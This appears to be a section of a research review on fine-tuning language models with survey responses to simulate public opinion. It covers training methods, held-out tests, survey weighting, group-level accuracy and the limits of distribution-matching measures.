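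Training on individual respondents preserves combinations of traits. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the GSS and a national health survey. Each prompt describes one respondent by traits such as sex, age, race, marital status, citizenship, education, occupation and income, and the model is trained to predict that person's answer to one question. The model can learn from an older Black conservative as one person, whereas SubPOP would count the same person separately among Black, conservative and other respondents. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind with about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in social science experiments.

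Each example contains one person's answer and moves the model toward it, but the effects of many examples average out. An answer of C raises the model's score for C, and an answer of A lowers it. If 20, 50 and 30 percent of similar people chose A, B and C, the average gradient over their answers is the same as in the worked example. In theory, then, training on enough individual answers leads to the same distribution.

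The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on individual answers from the GSS and two other surveys. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the typical variety of the models' answers was within 10 percent of people's, though one model had become less varied early in training. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), fine-tuning on the World Values Survey made models better at predicting single answers but reduced the spread of their responses. Some of those models were fine-tuned with preference training, which doesn't aim to reproduce the share of people who gave each answer, but ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the spread. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on individual answers should therefore check the variety of its responses as well as its accuracy.

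Treating each answer as a separate example loses the links between one person's answers, such as whether people who favour gun permits also favour the death penalty. Kim and Lee (2023) keep those links in *AI-Augmented Surveys*. They freeze the language model and use it only to turn each question's text into numbers. Small added modules then learn 50 numbers for each respondent, based on all of that person's other answers, and 50 for each survey year. The method covers 68,846 GSS respondents, but it reduces every question to two options, so "agree" and "strongly agree" become the same answer. It also can't simulate somebody who never took the survey, because that person has no answers to learn from.

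Survey shares are unreliable for groups with few respondents. To make better use of these groups, Huang and colleagues add a second stage after ordinary training on the shares. It is based on the differences in answers between groups that vary in only one trait, such as rural and urban people of the same age and sex. They estimate each difference from many such pairs, so a small group can benefit from the answers of larger ones.

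### Testing on questions, groups and surveys held out of training

The test data should match the intended use. If a researcher holds out some respondents but trains on the same questions, as Namikoshi and colleagues did, the test shows only whether the model can predict other people's answers to those questions, not whether it can predict answers to new ones. When real answers to a question are available, Huang and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions with the share of respondents who gave each answer in its training data. If the predictions are no closer to the truth than those shares, a pollster might as well use the shares directly.

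Suh and colleagues tested on three kinds of held-out data: about 500 OpinionQA questions from surveys they hadn't used for training, groups absent from the training data (including every age group), and 133 questions from the 2022 GSS, which a different organisation runs. Wei and Zhu trained on the GSS from 2000 to 2021 and predicted the 2022 answers.

Holding out a question is a less strict test if closely related questions remain in the training data. The GSS often adds or drops whole sets of questions, so Kim and Lee also ran a test with entire sets held out.

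A low average distance could mean only that the model has learned how people in general answer surveys. Cao and colleagues check for this by putting the wrong country in the prompt. If the distance barely changes, the model makes little use of the country's name. The same check works for demographic groups.

### Where representativeness enters

Training a model on a representative survey doesn't automatically make the model representative, because the training software has only the information about the population that the researcher supplies. In SubPOP, the survey weights correct the mix of people within each group. Suppose 60 percent of a survey's Southern respondents have degrees, but only 30 percent of Southern adults do. Suppose also that 70 percent of the graduates support a policy, against 40 percent of the others. The unweighted answers would put Southern support at 58 percent, and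 weighting by education would lower it to 49 percent.

| | Graduates' share of the group | Support in the South |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 60% | 58% |
| With weights | 30% | 49% |

Without the survey weights, the training target shows a majority that doesn't exist in the population. A model that learned this wrong figure perfectly would still reach zero loss, and testing it against other unweighted answers wouldn't reveal the error. Skobelev and colleagues, for example, compare their models with unweighted survey answers, so their results show how well a model matches the respondents, who may differ from the population.

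Leaving out the weights does less harm when the prompt includes the traits that the weights correct for. A model trained on individual Southerners' answers, with each person's education in the prompt, can learn both figures, 70 and 40 percent, from the unweighted data. The researcher can then combine them in the correct proportions to get 49 percent. Kim and Lee apply survey weights when they add up the predictions for individuals. Wei and Zhu list no weights in their training recipe but apply them when they estimate national averages. This approach fails for traits missing from the prompt. If the survey has too many heavy internet users and the prompts don't mention internet use, the model's answers will lean toward theirs.

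The choice of groups also affects whom the model learns to represent. SubPOP gives every group the same number of examples, so Hindus, who made up 0.9 percent of respondents in one ATP survey, get as many as white people, who made up 66 percent. Suh and colleagues suspect this is why the improvement was similar across groups. The training data has no prompts about the opinion of the public as a whole. A user who wants a national figure could prompt the model for men's and women's answers separately and weight them by each group's share of the adult population. The income groups wouldn't work for this, because the training data includes only people with incomes below $30,000 or of $100,000 or more.

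### How this differs from rebalancing the training text

A developer could instead try to correct the original text by giving more weight to pages from under-represented groups, but it is rarely possible to know who wrote each page. Reweighting would also give more influence only to the members of a group who write online, while a survey can include people who have never posted anything.

Survey data also give explicit links between a group's identity and its opinions, which a model must otherwise infer. Suh and colleagues note that such links are rare in training text. A forum post shows what one person thinks, usually without giving the writer's income or religion, and it doesn't show how many similar people disagree. A SubPOP example names the group and gives the share of its members who chose each answer.

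Survey fine-tuning adds almost none of the group's own language. The model learns how many people with low incomes chose each option, but the training data leaves out their reasons, their descriptions of their work and the words they use. At 150 tokens per example, SubPOP would also contain only about 10 million tokens, compared with 15 trillion in FineWeb. A corpus with more writing by poorer people could affect everything a model writes, including its stories and advice, whereas survey fine-tuning trains it to put the right probabilities on a few answer letters after one kind of prompt. Cao and colleagues say their trained models are suitable only for predicting survey answers, and they do not claim that the training would reduce bias in general use.

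## How much closer to the population does fine-tuning bring the answers?

Fine-tuning on survey answers brought models closer to real respondents in each of the main studies, but the size of the gain depends on how unfamiliar the test is. The studies also use different data. Kim and Lee train and test on the GSS, as do Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *AlignSurvey*. Suh and colleagues train on Pew's ATP and keep the GSS for testing. Two studies don't use the GSS. Cao and colleagues use the World Values Survey, and *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments on national samples of Americans.

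### New questions from another survey

The SubPOP models were trained only on Pew questions. The 133 GSS questions are a demanding test because a different organisation wrote them, drew the sample and weighted the answers.

Suh and colleagues calculated two reference points for the resulting distances. The first is an even spread over the options, which has an average Wasserstein distance of 0.208 from the real answers. The second is sampling noise, the mismatch that even a perfect model would show. To estimate it, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples from the original respondents, allowing repeats, and measured how far each sample's answers were from those of the full set. The average distance was 0.033.

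Fine-tuning can therefore be expected to remove only the part of a model's distance above 0.033. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, started at 0.160 and ended at 0.096:

share of the removable gap closed = (0.160 − 0.096) ÷ (0.160 − 0.033) = 0.064 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 50 percent

The other three models closed a similar share.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | Share of removable gap closed |
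|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.206 | 0.121 | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.196 | 0.113 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.187 | 0.115 | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.160 | 0.096 | 50% |

These shares are probably slightly too high, because model error and sampling noise partly cancel, which makes subtracting one from the other only an approximation. On the OpinionQA questions, which come from Pew surveys left out of training, the same models closed 41 to 49 percent of the gap.

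On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.160 means an error of 16 percentage points, and 0.096 means about 10. With a 10-point error, a pollster can tell that a policy is very popular, but not which side has a majority when opinion is close. The noise in the real survey is equivalent to about 3 points.

The gain also varies by subject. Llama-2-7B's distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a survey about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on one about guns. SubPOP's training surveys include one that covers scientists but none devoted to guns, so the difference may partly reflect how closely the training questions resemble the test questions.

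### Which groups gain most?

Suh and colleagues report results for each group. The table gives Llama-3-70B's distances on the GSS questions for 12 of the 22.

| Group | Sampling noise | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 0.036 | 0.180 | 0.108 | 50% |
| College graduates | 0.019 | 0.137 | 0.077 | 51% |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.026 | 0.171 | 0.086 | 59% |
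| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.021 | 0.179 | 0.082 | 61% |
| Men | 0.017 | 0.150 | 0.079 | 53% |
| Women | 0.016 | 0.151 | 0.080 | 53% |
| Black | 0.029 | 0.139 | 0.094 | 41% |
| White | 0.014 | 0.153 | 0.083 | 50% |
| Democrats | 0.020 | 0.128 | 0.076 | 48% |
| Republicans | 0.023 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 57% |
| Atheists | 0.021 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 23% |
| Muslims | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.158 | 40% |

Before fine-tuning, the model predicted men and women equally well and high earners slightly worse than low earners, so on this measure it had no skew toward male or rich respondents to correct. It predicted college graduates better than people without a high school diploma, and fine-tuning reduced that difference only from 0.043 to 0.031. The difference in accuracy between the parties shrank much more, from 0.059 to 0.017.

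The model predicted Black respondents' answers better than white respondents' before fine-tuning but worse afterward, because white respondents gained more. Much of the difference between the two groups after fine-tuning could be sampling noise, since the GSS interviews fewer Black people. Subtracting the noise makes the distances almost equal, at 0.065 for Black respondents and 0.069 for white respondents. Noise can't explain the result for atheists, whose distance fell by less than a quarter of the removable gap.

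The average distance of 0.096 weights every group equally, so the high distances for Hindus and Muslims raise it as much as they would if those groups were much larger. For most large groups, the distance after fine-tuning was about 0.08.

Fine-tuning also helped with groups that were missing from the training data. SubPOP contains no examples by age, yet fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on it closed an average of 45 percent of the gap for the four age groups in OpinionQA. The distance for people aged 65 and over fell from 0.195 to 0.115 but remained the largest of the four. The gain was smaller for some other new groups, such as Orthodox Christians (30 percent) and people whose race the survey records as "other" (28 percent). Suh and colleagues suggest that this last group is too varied for a model to infer its opinions from those of the racial groups in the training data.

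More fine-tuning data would bring the answers closer to the population's, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP produced 72 to 78 percent of the full dataset's improvement on OpinionQA. Extending the trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its OpinionQA distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the sampling noise.

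If all the extra data came from new questions, the model would need about 80,000 of them. Pew runs about 20 ATP surveys a year, and the ones in SubPOP each had about 60 usable questions, so Pew would need more than 60 years to ask that many. Older polls could supply them sooner. Kim and Lee counted 643,283 questions from national surveys of US adults in the Roper Center's archive, although many probably repeat one another.

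### Does the model learn about groups or about surveys?

A fine-tuned model could improve just by learning how people in general answer surveys, so Cao and colleagues also tested theirs with the wrong country in the prompt.

Seven models were trained on answers from 46 countries to 150 World Values Survey questions. They were then tested on 17 countries left out of training (eight African and 11 medium-income, with Nigeria and Morocco in both groups) and on a later block of the questionnaire. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model. The second row combines one test on the training countries with two on new countries.

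| Test | Before fine-tuning | After, wrong country named | After, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| New countries, familiar questions | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| New questions | 0.132 | 0.077 | 0.073 |

When the prompt named the wrong country, nearly four fifths of the improvement remained on familiar questions and more than nine tenths on new ones. The model therefore mostly learned how people in general answer such questions, and it made little use of the country's name when the question was new. This is useful for estimating an overall response distribution but much less useful for finding out how Peru differs from Thailand. The models' answers also varied less between countries than people's did.

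Part of the chat version's gain came from its poor starting point. The base version of the same model was already at 0.094 on the new questions before fine-tuning, which lowered it only to 0.081.

The models also improved on a separate survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. After fine-tuning, the Llama 3 chat model picked the most popular answer 56 percent of the time for one set of countries, up from 47 percent, and 57 percent of the time for another, up from 45 percent. Cao and colleagues still caution against using language models, fine-tuned or not, to simulate survey results.

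Suh and colleagues ran a similar check on groups within the United States. They named one education group in the prompt and compared the model's answers with those of another group. Before fine-tuning, the distances between the answers had no sensible pattern. Afterward, they grew with the gap in education between the two groups, as they do between real people. The model had trained on only two of the six education groups, so it had learned something about education in general. This doesn't show how much of the total improvement depends on the group's name. That share could be small, because groups within one country often give similar answers.

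### Filling gaps in fifty years of the GSS

Kim and Lee instead test how well a model can reconstruct answers that the GSS did not collect. Their data cover 3,699 questions, each reduced to two options, from 33 rounds of the survey between 1972 and 2021. They hid about a tenth of the data, trained the model on the rest, had it predict the hidden part, and repeated this ten times. They ran three versions of the test, hiding individual answers at random, all answers to a question in a given year, or, in the hardest version, all answers to a question in every year.

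For individual predictions, they report AUC, the probability that the model assigned a higher chance of agreeing to someone who agreed with a statement than to someone who disagreed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To estimate national opinion, they averaged the individual predictions using survey weights. The table gives results for their best version, built on Alpaca-7B, a small open model.

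| Hidden data | AUC | National estimates within 5 points of the real figure |
|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers | 0.868 | 92% |
| A question's answers in one year | 0.862 | 74% |
| A question's answers in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

For entirely new questions, about two thirds of the model's national estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. The model is therefore much better at extending existing General Social Survey data than at estimating answers to questions that have never been asked.

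Even the high AUC scores come partly from predicting popular answers. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' profiles, so that each prediction used someone else's profile, AUC in the missing-year test fell from 0.857 to 0.720. A model can therefore score moderately well without valid information about the individual. Its AUC on entirely new questions was slightly below 0.720.

Matrix factorization, a standard statistical method, had an AUC of 0.856 for missing individual answers, almost as high as the language model's. It fills gaps in a table by finding patterns in the rest, without using the wording of the questions. The language model had a larger advantage for missing years, although the paper gives two sets of figures, 0.862 against 0.807 in the main results and 0.829 against 0.728 in a later comparison.

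A simple trend line also estimated national opinion more accurately than the language model, with an average error of 3.0 points against 3.8. The language model did better when the nearest year with data was at least three years away, with an error of 4.7 points against 5.4. It could also make an estimate from a single year of data, with an average error of 5.1 points, whereas a trend line needs at least two years. For that case, Kim and Lee did not compare the model with the obvious alternative of assuming that opinion never changed.

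For example, the GSS question on same-sex marriage used in the study appeared only in the seven rounds from 2006 to 2018, but the model's estimates of support in earlier years followed the gradual rise that other polls recorded from 1992 onward.

Kim and Lee also compared the model's estimates with 624 results from other pollsters in years when the GSS had not asked the question. The average difference was 12.0 points. The GSS itself was only slightly closer to other pollsters, differing from them by an average of 11.2 points when both asked the same question in the same year. Because real surveys differ this much, the comparison can't confirm that the model is accurate to within a few points.

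The model's predictions are least accurate for people with less education, people with lower incomes, racial minorities, and political independents. The differences are small but consistent across all three tests. For missing years, AUC was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for those without a high school diploma, and 0.013 higher for the top income group than for the bottom one.

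Matrix factorization produced similar gaps without using any text, so internet text probably isn't the only cause. Kim and Lee conclude that some people's opinions are probably harder to predict from their other opinions. Strong partisans are easier to predict, for example, because their views tend to go together. If Kim and Lee are right, neither more balanced training text nor a representative survey would remove the whole gap. Black respondents make up only about 14 percent of the GSS in each year, which could also contribute to the gap, because both methods learn from that survey.

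In a small trial, Kim and Lee also adjusted the language model itself with LoRA instead of keeping it frozen, but this produced little further gain.

### Individual answers and experiments

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the SurveyLM models for *AlignSurvey* in two stages. The first used 44,021 interview dialogues and 411,174 records from American, European and Chinese surveys, including the ATP. The second used data for specific tasks, including GSS answers.

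On the GSS test, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B predicted 51.5 percent of individual answers correctly, up from 25.3 percent before fine-tuning. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, predicted 32.8 percent correctly without fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also combined the individual predictions into a response distribution, and fine-tuning reduced its distance to the real one from 1.24 to 0.18. These distances can exceed 1, so they aren't comparable with SubPOP's.

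The improvement probably overstates how much the models learned about people. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B got 1.6 percent of GSS answers right, far below chance on an ordinary multiple-choice question. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so part of the gain came from learning the answer format. The paper's main text also doesn't state whether the GSS test questions were new to the models. If they weren't, a model could score well by remembering the usual answer to each one.

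A test by Lin and colleagues suggests that learning from other surveys doesn't always transfer. They skipped the second stage of training and tested the models on their own questionnaire. The Qwen version had been trained on hundreds of thousands of answers to other surveys, but it got only 36 percent of answers right, compared with 56 percent after both stages, and its distance was 2.00 instead of 0.05. This conflicts with SubPOP's success on the GSS, though the SubPOP models were trained directly on response distributions and stayed within one country. Lin and colleagues also report especially large gains for rural, elderly and lower-income people, but on their own Chinese data, not the GSS.

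Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments with 2.9 million answers. In a typical experiment, researchers give people different texts to read and then ask everyone the same question. The models, called Socrates, predicted each person's answer from that person's traits, the text they read and the question. The table gives the best average distances for the version built on Llama-3-8B, with sampling noise calculated in much the same way as for SubPOP.

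| What was new to the model | Before fine-tuning | After | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole experiment | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| The question | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| The text people read | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.090 |

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B gave the best result on new experiments. It reduced the model's distance from 0.205 to 0.151, closing about two thirds of the removable gap. Before fine-tuning, the model did no better than an even spread of answers, which had a distance of 0.203. GPT-4o's distance was 0.174, or 0.161 with five examples in the prompt.

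When only the text was new, the distance fell below the sampling noise. This was the easiest of the three tests because the model had trained on answers to the same question from people who had read other texts. If the texts have little effect, those answers are a good prediction.

Fine-tuning improved the distribution of responses but not the predictions for individuals. On new experiments, the Qwen model's accuracy for single answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. This trade-off is partly arithmetic. Suppose a third of similar people answer 3 on a seven-point scale, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. A model that always predicts 4 is wrong by an average of 0.67 points, but it describes a population with no disagreement. A model that predicts each answer a third of the time describes the population perfectly, but its average error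 is 0.89 points because it can't match answers to people. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) notes that most fine-tuning studies compare distributions and not individual predictions, so their results are poor evidence of how well a model can predict a particular person's answers.

Kolluri and colleagues also found that fine-tuning reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted demographic groups by about 10 percent. The match with real answers improved for every group, by an average of 28.5 percent. Because the gap shrank by less than the error did, it grew relative to the typical error.

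### Would newer models gain as much?

Most of these results come from small, open models that are now old. SurveyLM's three models have seven or eight billion parameters, and Cao and colleagues stopped at 32 billion because of the compute that larger models require. SubPOP's Llama-3-70B is the largest fine-tuned model in these studies.

Studies from 2026 use newer models, but of about the same size as before. Skobelev and colleagues used the GSS and other surveys to train and test four models, including versions of Qwen 3.5, a model family from that year, with two and four billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Afterward, their answers were about as varied as people's. Wei and Zhu used a 14-billion-parameter model, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used three models with four to 12 billion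 parameters. None of these studies fine-tuned a leading commercial model.

A stronger model might gain less, because it starts closer to people's answers. In SubPOP, Llama-3-70B's distance on the GSS fell by 0.064, compared with 0.085 for Llama-2-7B, although both closed about half of the removable gap. Claude Opus 4.6, without survey fine-tuning, had a distance of about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked it for percentages on economic questions. That is about as close as the fine-tuned Llama-3-70B came on OpinionQA, although the questions and groups were different. Fine-tuning a 2026 model of that strength could still improve its answers, but we can't tell by how much from the older results.

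A larger model doesn't always give a better result. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three related models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the models' average distances were 0.081, 0.075 and 0.078.

### Do invented people come closer to the census?

In SubPOP, the model learns to match the shares of answers within each group. Because the prompt names the group, the model can do this for Southerners without data on how many Americans live in the South. The census has a role only through the survey weights, so these results do not show a model moving toward the census.

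None of these survey fine-tuning studies tests whether the people a model invents become more like the population. GPT-3.5 left most people without a high school diploma out of a list of fictional Americans, and a model fine-tuned to predict their answers better might still do the same.

The training questions used in these studies make fine-tuning less likely to improve the people a model invents. Kim and Lee removed the GSS questions about demographic facts and kept those about attitudes, behaviour and knowledge. Suh and colleagues left out GSS questions whose answers follow directly from the group named in the prompt. This made sense for predicting opinions, but it left the studies with little information about how common each kind of person is.

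Researchers in a separate field, population synthesis, create artificial people to match official statistics, often for planning. *A Deep Generative Framework for Joint Households and Individuals Population Synthesis* (2024) describes a specialised model, fine-tuned until its invented households matched the totals for small areas called census tracts. A statistical test found no significant difference on any trait. *LLMSynthor* (2025) uses a language model to generate households in South Carolina whose incomes, ages, jobs and races closely match the ACS. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2025) also applies a language model to this task. These methods are designed to match the make-up of the population, so their success is not evidence that training on opinions would have the same effect.

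A simple, direct test would be to repeat Zhou and colleagues' experiment on one model before and after survey fine-tuning. Each time, researchers would ask the model for random samples of Americans and compare their age, sex, race, education and income with official figures. They would have to choose those figures carefully. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), which compares a published set of invented people with government statistics, notes that a census and a register of residents count people differently, and that the real population keeps changing after the invented one is fixed.

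## What does fine-tuning leave wrong?

Researchers mostly measure the gains from survey fine-tuning by the average distance between a model's answers and people's. A model can have a low average distance and still get the differences between groups wrong, and pollsters often want to know those differences. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate the problem with three invented models of a population with three equally large groups. Everyone answers a question on a scale from 0 to 10, and the table gives the average answers.

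| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Model that erases differences | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Model that exaggerates differences | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Model that misplaces differences | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

All three models exactly match the distribution of responses in the whole population. One gives every group the same distribution of answers as the whole population, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third swaps the answers of groups B and C. If a high score meant distrust of vaccines, a health ministry relying on the third model would aim its campaign at group B instead of group C.

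### Accuracy, variation and group structure

Da Silva and colleagues use three measures to tell such models apart. The first, accuracy, is one minus the average Wasserstein distance between each group's real answers and the model's.

The amount of variation is measured by the median distance across all pairs of groups. Dividing the model's median by the survey's gives a ratio, which is 1 when the groups differ by the right amount. The score is the ratio or its inverse, whichever is smaller, so halving the differences and doubling them both give 0.5.

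Group structure is the pattern of which groups answer alike and which differ. Its score is the rank correlation between the model's distances and the survey's across all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as 0. The overall score combines the three:

fidelity = (accuracy × variation × structure)^(1/3)

| Invented model | Accuracy | Variation | Structure | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
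| Erases differences | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates differences | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Misplaces differences | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the same for all three models. The model with the swapped groups scores zero on structure because it puts A and B furthest apart, while A and C are furthest apart in reality. Multiplying the scores is strict, since a single zero makes the product zero, but readers who disagree can use the three scores separately.

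The researchers applied these measures to the World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust that Boelaert and colleagues used. The groups came from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. The researchers tested six open models, with two to 31 billion parameters, both as released and after fine-tuning for Germany or Mexico. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra only as released and used the older Mixtral model as a reference. There are 164 results, one for each combination of model version, question and method of questioning.

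Median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 results, and accuracy never was. Assuming that every group gives the survey's average answer was at least as accurate as the model in 157 cases, and in 52 of them the model's error was more than twice as large. The comparison somewhat favors the assumption, because a pollster with a new question wouldn't know the survey average. Still, an accuracy of 0.83 is weak evidence that a model has captured anything about particular groups.

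Increasing the differences between a model's groups would not be enough. Among the 52 results for models as released, excluding Mixtral, 43 understated the differences between groups and nine overstated them. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1, so the added differences in the other eight were mostly in the wrong places.

Some of the low structure scores probably come from noise in the survey. The groups average about 39 respondents, so even a perfect model couldn't reproduce every difference between them. But noise can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Terra reached a fidelity of 0.73 on religious attendance, which requires a structure score of at least 0.45. On the other three questions, its fidelity was between 0.27 and 0.42. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, scored 0 on religious attendance, so newer models may be getting better at reproducing group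 differences, at least on some topics.

The scores don't fit the common complaint that language models favor rich, male and educated people. Da Silva and colleagues also calculated fidelity within single demographic groups, which measures how well a model captures differences among, for example, women of different ages and countries. Average fidelity was almost the same for women (0.25) and men (0.24), and higher for people with little education (0.27) than for the highly educated (0.22). It was lowest for students (0.17) and among the highest for people aged 75 and over (0.32), although both figures are based on few groups.

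### Training on one answer per country

Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned the six open models with the method from *CultureLLM* (2024), which uses one answer per question to represent a whole country. The method starts from 50 World Values Survey questions chosen to cover the survey's topics. The Mexican training set had 1,050 examples and the German one had 2,100, and neither included the four test questions.

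The table shows each model's results in the country it was trained for. Six models, four questions and two methods of questioning give 48 comparisons per country.

| | German training, German groups | Mexican training, Mexican groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in match with the country's average answers | −0.084 | +0.038 |
| Median variation score, before and after | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.42 |
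| Change in structure | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Average change in fidelity | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Comparisons in which fidelity rose | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Fine-tuning on Mexican survey data moved answers toward the Mexican average, but fine-tuning on German data moved them away from the German average. Neither improved fidelity on average, either for the target country or across all five countries. The Mexican version would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only the match with the average.

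The models lose variation because the training data contain nothing about differences within a country. In an extreme case, after German training, a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave identical written answers about trust for both groups in at least half of all pairs. Its accuracy on that question fell from 0.59 to 0.35.

Some gains don't show in the averages. Training on Mexican data raised the fidelity of Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B on religious attendance from 0.59 to 0.73. That model and a small version of Google's Gemma 4 improved on average under both kinds of training. But no model improved on all four questions under both ways of asking them.

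*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) also reports that training on the World Values Survey alone could make a model's versions of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia text and short scenarios about social norms made those versions more distinct, with the scenarios helping most. The results varied, and the paper describes a trade-off between keeping cultures distinct, performing well on tasks and retaining knowledge.

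### Does training on whole distributions avoid the problem?

These results are evidence against teaching a model one answer per country. They don't show whether training on response distributions, as Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues do, has the same fault. Da Silva and colleagues tested both of those methods only on the two-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Median match with the average | Median structure | Median fidelity |
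|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Cao and colleagues' country distributions | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| SubPOP's distributions for US groups | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Training on country distributions brought the model closer to the average in seven of eight comparisons. Its fidelity rose in three, fell in three and stayed at zero in two. The training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries, so part of the gain may come from training on the answers.

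Fine-tuning on SubPOP lowered fidelity in six of eight comparisons, which is surprising for a method that trains on differences between groups. But SubPOP describes Americans by one trait at a time, while the test groups combined several traits and came from five countries, so the test was far from what SubPOP was designed for. Both improvements were on religious attendance, which SubPOP covers with eight questions, while it has none on happiness or political ideology. Da Silva and colleagues conclude only that the training doesn't automatically transfer to groups in other countries.

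Suh and colleagues report that on GSS questions, SubPOP's training gives average distances 39 to 42 percent lower than those of the best methods they compared it with. Supporters of fine-tuning can cite this as evidence that the training works well on the population it was made for, but an average distance over groups measures accuracy, not group structure. A fair test would measure structure for many combinations of traits within the United States, using a larger model and questions left out of training.

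### Correcting some groups at the expense of others

To save effort, a developer might train a model only on the groups it represents worst. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele tested how this affects the other groups. They described 63 personas by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education, and had models rate how important God is in each persona's life from 1 to 10. Real people's answers average 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

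For each of two models, the researchers picked the five personas whose answers least matched those of real people. They then trained the model on the most common answers that those five kinds of people gave to about 200 other questions, none about religion. The five worst personas for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, were all American. One was a man aged 30 to 49 with a medium education. Before training, the model answered "5" for him 90 percent of the time, while 37 percent of real men in that group answered "10".

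Training took less than 14 minutes and reduced the Wasserstein distance for all five, by an average of 17 percent. The average change for the other 58 personas was small and not statistically significant. Dividing them by country gives a very different picture:

| Bielik's untargeted personas | Number | Average change in distance | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 23 | +50% | 3 | 20 |
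| Slovak | 23 | −10% | 20 | 3 |
| American | 12 | +6% | 6 | 6 |

The training raised the model's ratings for people in general, which helped in a country about as religious as the United States but hurt in a secular one. The distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251 percent, and after the training Bielik's five worst personas were all Chinese.

Before fine-tuning, the other model, Qwen3-4B from China, did worst on five Chinese personas. Training on their answers made its results worse for four of the five. It also increased the distance for other Chinese personas by 28 percent, while reducing it for American ones by 14 percent. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that Qwen's post-training had discouraged answers that might seem dismissive of religion. A simpler possibility is that, because the training left out every question about religion, both models learned which numbers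 to give in general rather than how religious anyone is. In that case, Bielik's improvement would be partly due to luck.

A single question is weak evidence, and the training set included only the targeted groups. Training on data that covers all groups can teach the model to distinguish between them, and fine-tuning on SubPOP did improve results across its 22 groups. The risk is greatest when a developer fixes the most visible failure and then checks only the overall average.

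### Do answers to different questions fit together?

People's opinions are also correlated. Someone who favours one policy may be likely to oppose another, and a simulated public without these correlations would mislead a party that wanted to know which policies it could combine. Williams and colleagues tested for such correlations by comparing phi-3 under persona prompts with *OpinionGPT*, whose versions were trained on different groups' Reddit posts.

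For each survey question, the researchers calculated the average answer in each of ten groups. For every pair of questions, they then measured whether the groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. This gave one set of correlations for people and one for each method. Finally, they correlated each method's set with the set for people. A result of 1 means the model has the same pattern as people, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

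| | Individual questions | Questions grouped into 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| *OpinionGPT* | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Real answers, shuffled between groups | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One random half of respondents against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*OpinionGPT* did worse here, although it had matched the groups' response distributions better. Williams and colleagues suggest that its separately trained versions may have diverged, whereas persona prompts draw on one shared model. Since the test uses only group averages, a model that got every group's average right would automatically pass. *OpinionGPT*'s closer match must therefore have come largely from something other than correct differences between groups. One possible source is the variety of its answers, which were more diverse than phi-3's and often more diverse than people's, while persona prompts often collapsed to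 a single answer.

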